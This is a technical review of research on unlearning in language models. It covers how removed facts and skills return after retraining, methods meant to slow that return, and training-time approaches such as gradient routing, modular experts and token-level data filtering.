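According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, retraining should get the model to try to answer again. If it then answers the held-out questions correctly, it can't have learned those answers from the retraining, so they must already have been in the weights.

The underlying standard is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let *U*(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

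*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the unlearned weights should be no different except by chance.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and questions from MMLU and WMDP. For each set they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They define

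recovery rate = unlearned model's held-out accuracy / original model's held-out accuracy

with both models measured after the same retraining. For facts that the model had learned in its main training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, as long as unlearning had cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on retained questions. Much of the lost accuracy on the dates came back even when they made RMU so strong that the model did no better than guessing on the retained questions.

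The rate includes correct guesses, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 68%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 60%. Guessing alone would be expected to score 25%, so the model would have recovered 35 of the 43 points above chance, or 81%.

Facts that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods. They fine-tuned Llama on invented names and random birth years, then made it forget them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, so a model that had known nearly every birthday would score about 35% at most after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier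 to undo, though they tried only one such dataset.

Mistakes in how the test is built can change its result. In an early version of the birthday data, a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of it no longer came back.

### Why the test doesn't carry over to skills

Practising 47 × 83 makes a model better at 52 × 61. If a model is retrained on some multiplications and can then solve others, it may have recovered an old skill or learned a new one, and testing it on held-out problems can't show which. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover capabilities, such as coding, because it is hard to divide coding into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

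The researchers found this problem in WMDP's cybersecurity questions, some of which ask which inputs would make a short program return a particular value. Anyone who learns to trace one such program can answer the other questions of this type, so the researchers removed them, along with near-duplicates. They filtered strictly on purpose, keeping only 785 of 3,260 questions.

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn more generally that some tests add substantial new information to the model. This is almost unavoidable when testing for skills.

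To judge how quickly a removed skill returns, researchers need to train a second model without that skill and measure how quickly it learns it. Facts are easier to test, because researchers can invent new birthdays and measure how quickly the same model learns them. They can't do this with multiplication, because a model that can already multiply has no new multiplication to learn.

Retraining on a neighbouring skill is a partial substitute. *Reveal and Release* includes an unintended test of this kind, in which training on places and dates restored some of the ability to pick out people's names. But practice with places may itself help a little with people's names, and measuring how much would require a control.

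### Why facts return, and attempts to slow their return

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, offers an explanation of why forgotten facts return so easily. A model's internal activity varies from one text to the next, and a few dominant directions account for most of that variation. The paper reports that unlearning mostly changes the activity along these directions and that retraining often reverses over 90% of the change. Unlearning changes little along the many minor directions, but retraining reverses a smaller share of those changes.

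A simplified analysis, which treats the effects of training as linear, predicts how much of the change retraining will undo along a direction *k*:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σₖ²*T* is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses about 95% of the change along it, but only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

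The paper proposes ignoring the dominant directions when unlearning, so that the changes fall on the minor ones. It uses Deeb and Roger's held-out test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, starting from a method that pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs away from their original values. The filter in the last two rows is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update.

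| Method | MMLU | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| Base method | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Base + minor directions | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Base + filter | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Base + both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After retraining, the model had about a fifth of its original above-chance score with both additions, compared with 94% with the base method. Most of that improvement came from the earlier filter. Targeting minor directions alone made only a small difference, but it helped further when combined with the filter. The pattern was similar for biology questions and historical dates.

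*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method meant to prevent a model from learning unwanted skills. When the input to a feed-forward neuron's nonlinear function is far below zero, small changes to the neuron's weights hardly affect its output, so almost no training signal passes through it. The researchers briefly train a throwaway copy of the model on unwanted material to see which neurons become more active. In the original model, they then push those neurons' inputs well below zero on such material, while suppressing unwanted answers and preserving ordinary performance.

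The gains over rival methods were mostly small. After 125 steps of retraining, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with the best rival and 65.4% with no defence. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered. When the attacker's questions differed from those used to build the defence, sealing gave the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, no protection. After five epochs, the attacker could extract 92.9% of the answers on the paper's scale, compared with 90.9% with no defence.

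In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, sealing kept the extraction score lowest throughout, but the gap to the next-lowest score shrank between the fifth and tenth epochs. The researchers say this comparison doesn't show that the sealed model learned more slowly throughout, because it also started with a lower score.

The paper tested only facts, although its title uses the word "capability". If someone made a model resistant to relearning multiplication, slow relearning would no longer show that the skill was gone. The control model, which was never trained on multiplication, would need the same treatment. Otherwise, the savings ratio would reflect both how much the first model had forgotten and how hard it had become to teach.

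### Comparing skills with facts

None of these experiments removes both a skill and a set of facts from the same model and compares their return after the same amount of retraining. In separate experiments, both came back almost completely. Llama 3 8B recovered at least 88% of its accuracy on held-out facts, and Qwen2.5-7B returned to 97% of its original GSM8K score after one round of unlearning at the higher rate. But the retraining data contained no information about the held-out facts, whereas Qwen was retrained on mathematics. Both figures also come from the end of a fixed amount of retraining, so they don't show which came back faster.

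It also matters when the model learned the material. Models learn facts about TOFU's fictional authors in a brief fine-tuning at the end, but they learn arithmetic and coding over the main training. Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays suggests that recently taught facts can be easier to remove for good, so comparing TOFU with arithmetic could make facts look less durable than they are.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments on Yi-6B. They used gradient ascent to make the model forget code and abstracts in one experiment and facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset in another, and measured how far its internal activity had shifted from the original. At the lowest learning rate, relearning reversed 78% of the shift for code and abstracts and 47% for the facts about authors. At a somewhat higher rate, it reversed 88% and 55%. This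 is only weak evidence that skills return more completely than facts. The shifts were 5 to 19 times as large for code and abstracts, half of that material (the abstracts) isn't a skill, and the percentages measure internal activity rather than test performance.

There are also reasons to expect skills to return in fewer steps than facts. Every multiplication problem uses the same mechanism, while each birthday has to be restored separately unless the model suppresses all birthdays in the same way. The analysis of dominant directions also supports this expectation, since it links those directions to patterns common to many examples and the minor ones to details of single examples. If a skill consists mainly of common patterns, retraining should restore it quickly, and a method that confines unlearning to minor directions may barely affect it.

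A skill can return in fewer steps than a set of facts without having a lower savings ratio. Suppose the skill takes 40 steps to relearn and 400 to learn from nothing, while the facts take 200 and 2,000. The skill returns five times as fast, but the ratio is 0.1 for both, so the same proportion of the original learning survived.

A small experiment could compare how quickly facts and a skill return. Researchers could add invented birthdays to the training data of a model like Lee and colleagues' arithmetic model, then use the same method to suppress the birthdays and multiplication until the model did no better than guessing on either. They could then retrain one copy on the birthdays and another on multiplication, with the same number of tokens and the same choice of learning rates. The controls would be new birthdays for the facts and a model trained without multiplication for the skill.

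## Keeping a skill separate or absent from the start of training

Skills seem to be hard to remove from a finished model partly because the model uses the same weights for other things. Researchers can try to avoid this problem during training, either by confining the skill to a part of the network that they later delete or by leaving out the data that teaches it. Lee and colleagues' never-trained controls were small examples of leaving data out.

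### Following a batch through gradient routing

In an ordinary training step, the model predicts a batch of text, and a calculation that runs backwards through the network finds the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, kept the prediction as it was and changed the backward calculation, so that chosen texts update only chosen parts of the network. If *a* is the output of some component and *m* is a mask set for each text, they replace *a* with

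*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals *a*, so the prediction is the same. With *m* = 1 the component learns normally, and with *m* = 0 it learns nothing from that text.

In their main test, the researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to tell stories about trees and forests. They added neurons to some layers, trained the model from scratch with routing, deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

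Suppose that a batch contains a labelled tree story, a story about a dog and a tree story that the labelling missed:

1. All three stories pass through the whole network, including the extra neurons.
2. On the labelled tree story, the extra neurons learn at full speed. The original neurons in the same layers learn more slowly, not at all or even in reverse.
3. On the other two stories, all the neurons learn normally.

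The original neurons could therefore learn about trees from the missed story. But the extra neurons are active on it too, and they may already encode most of what the original neurons would learn from it. The push to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If the extra neurons have raised *p* for "forest" from 0.1 to 0.9, then 1 − *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the original neurons learn much less. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

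A comparison with an older design called DEMix supports this explanation. DEMix also has a separate module for tree stories, but the module is inactive on unlabelled stories, so it can't absorb anything from tree stories that weren't labelled. Deleting the module made the model better at tree stories unless the researchers had labelled all of them.

When the labels were incomplete, gradient routing removed more of the skill than filtering, which means discarding the labelled stories and training on the rest. This was true even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 tree stories. Filtering was the most durable method when the labels were complete. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

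The results for a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, are less clear. The researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about biological threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion wasn't selective. They then repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two of the biological documents. A small effect remained after this retraining. The loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biological text and 0.03 above it on web text, which raised perplexity by about 20% and 3%. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the score hardly changed the result, so the neurons had stored information about more than those words.

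### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the method to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights. They trained the model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer reserved for Spanish. After training, they deleted the reserved heads and neurons.

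| Text | Parts active during prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | all | reserved part |
| Labelled English | all except the reserved part | everything else |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

Only a quarter of the English stories had labels. On those stories, the rest of the network trained without the reserved part, which should reduce the general damage when the researchers delete it. Cloud and colleagues did not train their larger model this way.

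To test how the method coped with missed labels, Shilov and colleagues treated some of the Spanish stories as unlabelled. They then measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / Spanish tokens without labels

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering always has 100% leakage by this definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that larger ones may leak less, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million weights.

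A model might also predict Spanish badly just because it has become biased against Spanish words. To guard against this, the researchers adjusted one number for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss in their main comparisons. Most of the studies of language neurons lacked such a check.

They also removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). The researchers converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% of its training compute.

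| Measure | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general topics because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Selective masking had no such benefit. It weakened the model in biology slightly more than either filter did, but it also weakened it considerably in medicine and chemistry.

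Relearning meant fine-tuning until the model predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. After RMU, relearning took only 50 steps. With the weak filter as the control, the savings ratio is about 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for selective masking. The masked model therefore relearned biology no faster than a model that had never read the biology articles.

The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. It recovered faster than the weakly filtered model at first and then at about the same rate, so some of its biology knowledge was probably easy to recover. They tested relearning only on biology, which is more a body of knowledge than a skill, and not on Spanish.

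### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to several targets in one model. The team trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of these four topics had its own small module beside every main feed-forward layer. On virology text, training always updated the virology module but updated the shared part of the network only half the time.

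After training, a developer can switch the modules on in any of 16 combinations. Producing a model for each combination by filtering the training data would take 16 training runs. With complete labels, the method's results were close to those of filtering, both in what the model kept and in what it lost, and they stayed close after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed material. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of maximum entropy, the unlearning method in the comparison.

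The researchers measured removal by the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss, so a lower share means more thorough removal. When they labelled only half the data, the share for the removed subjects was 60% with their method and 85% with filtering. Even with their method, the model predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. These figures are averages, and the result for Lisp, the target most like a skill, could be weaker.

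The gap between models trained with and without a subject's data widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning language in general, which it can also do from other text, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject. They ran the experiment only once at each of the two largest sizes.

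When the labels were complete, a simpler approach did about as well. The researchers trained a model on data without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a small set of extra weights for each subject. But using several of these sets together made the model worse, whereas the modules could be combined freely.

### Leaving out the code expert

Some models are built from parts that different people can train separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, started with a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. They made seven copies of its feed-forward layers and trained each on 50 billion tokens from one collection, such as code, mathematics or news, with the rest of the model frozen. They then combined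 the trained copies as experts in one model.

Deleting an expert removes the weights that learned from its collection, so for that data it comes close to exact unlearning, Yoon and colleagues' strictest standard. But removing a collection doesn't necessarily remove a skill. Shi and colleagues report dropping only the news expert. Doing so lowered the score for writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Their other results suggest that dropping the code expert might not remove much coding ability.

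| Model | Coding | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 1.1% | 8.2% | 55.9% |
| Public model trained further on code | 21.0% | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| Public model trained further on mathematics | 15.8% | 53.1% | 50.6% |
| Combined model | 17.2% | 48.5% | 60.4% |

After training on mathematics alone, the model scored three-quarters as high on coding as it did after training on code, and almost as high as the combined model. If the mathematics expert adds similar coding ability to the combined model, a developer who wanted to remove coding would have to drop that expert too, and would lose most of the mathematics. Mathematics doesn't seem to depend on coding in the same way, since training on code didn't improve it.

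Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, come closer to showing the effect of leaving out a code expert. They added experts one at a time to a 7-billion-weight chat model already trained on some code and mathematics. The last two columns compare a model without the code expert and one with it.

| Test | Original model | With mathematics expert | With mathematics and code experts |
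|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 11.8 | 20.2 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 57.9 | 58.5 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 43.4 | 38.5 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 69.5 | 72.4 |

Without the code expert, the coding score was 58% lower. The only other scores that fell were safety, by about 3 points, and mathematics, by less than 1 point, while chat rose by 5 points. The removal was selective but incomplete, because the original model and the mathematics expert still produced a coding score of 20.2.

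Deleting the code expert from the finished model might remove even less. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, worked badly for training chat models, so they let each expert's training change those layers in its later stages and averaged the results. Some of what the model learned from code is therefore in the shared layers and would remain after the expert was deleted.

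### Training without the data

To find out which other abilities depend on a skill's training data, researchers have to train a model without that data. Pruning only shows which abilities depend on the same weights. When the skill is coding, the result depends on what replaces the code. Suppose a model is normally trained on 80 billion tokens of text and 20 billion of code. A researcher who removes the code can train on the remaining 80 billion tokens or add 20 billion more tokens of text. The first model may do worse just because it was trained on less data. The second is trained on more text than the original, and the gains from that text may hide a loss caused by removing the code.

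*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes both designs. It also describes an earlier experiment in which removing code harmed question answering in several fields. That experiment didn't control for the amount of data, so it is weak evidence that other abilities need code.

FlexOlmo's public model, a rough substitute for a newer experiment, was trained without any collection of code repositories. It solved about 1% of the coding tasks but scored 55.9% on MMLU, so a model can evidently acquire a fair amount of general knowledge with very little code. Without a matching model trained on code from the start, nobody can tell whether code would have raised the MMLU score. Code may help with reasoning, since further training on it raised the public model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 35.7% to 38.1%, even though its MMLU score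 collapsed.

Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents is a more precise way to leave data out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In an article on indoor farming, for example, it could mark a comment about salmonella and leave the rest. The researchers then either let the model read the marked tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

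With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The smallest model used roughly a thousandth of the largest one's compute, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be extrapolated beyond the models trained. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and they answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as ordinary models. Their MMLU scores fell substantially in medical subjects, slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

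Relearning results depended heavily on how thoroughly the data was filtered. Fine-tuning the largest model back to an ordinary model's level on medical text took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering with placeholders. The savings ratio for RMU is therefore about 0.67 with the document-filtered model as the control, but only 0.08 with the token-filtered one. If the control learned some of the skill from passages the filter missed, unlearning looks more complete than it was.

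Filtering by subject is likely to work less well for a skill such as coding. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens *about* medicine, while the tokens that build an ability may look unrelated to it. Ruis and colleagues found that documents demonstrating a procedure in code influenced a model's answers to mathematics questions. Small amounts of text can also matter, and Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from snippets in English documents. A filter for coding would have to catch every code snippet on a help page, and FlexOlmo's results suggest that the mathematics data would still teach some of the skill.

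### The cost of choosing in advance

All of these methods except the combined experts require a developer to choose the skill before the main training begins. With combined experts, a developer can add new experts later but can't remove what the original model has already learned. If a developer discovers after training that a skill is dangerous, they have to train the model again or use the methods for finished models, which are less effective at preventing relearning.

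Choosing in advance also involves a compromise between keeping the skill strong in one version of the model and removing it thoroughly from the other. In Shilov and colleagues' main biology experiment, the model was poor at biology even before they deleted the reserved part, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants to offer a capable version to approved users may have to accept less thorough removal in the public version.

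Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, may have found a way to leave the choice of skills until after training. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Without subject labels, the experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics, while those in an ordinary model of the same design specialised in things like prepositions. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores by about 1 percentage point, compared with over 10 in the ordinary model. As few as five examples were enough to choose which experts to keep.

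The researchers suggest that developers could switch off the experts for a risky subject, but their experiments only kept the experts for a wanted one. Even if a quarter of the experts is enough for mathematics, the other three-quarters may also be able to do it. To test removal, researchers would need to switch off the mathematics quarter, test the remaining experts on mathematics and everything else, and compare the results with those from switching off a random quarter. They would also need a stronger model, since this one solved only 12% of GSM8K before any experts were switched off.
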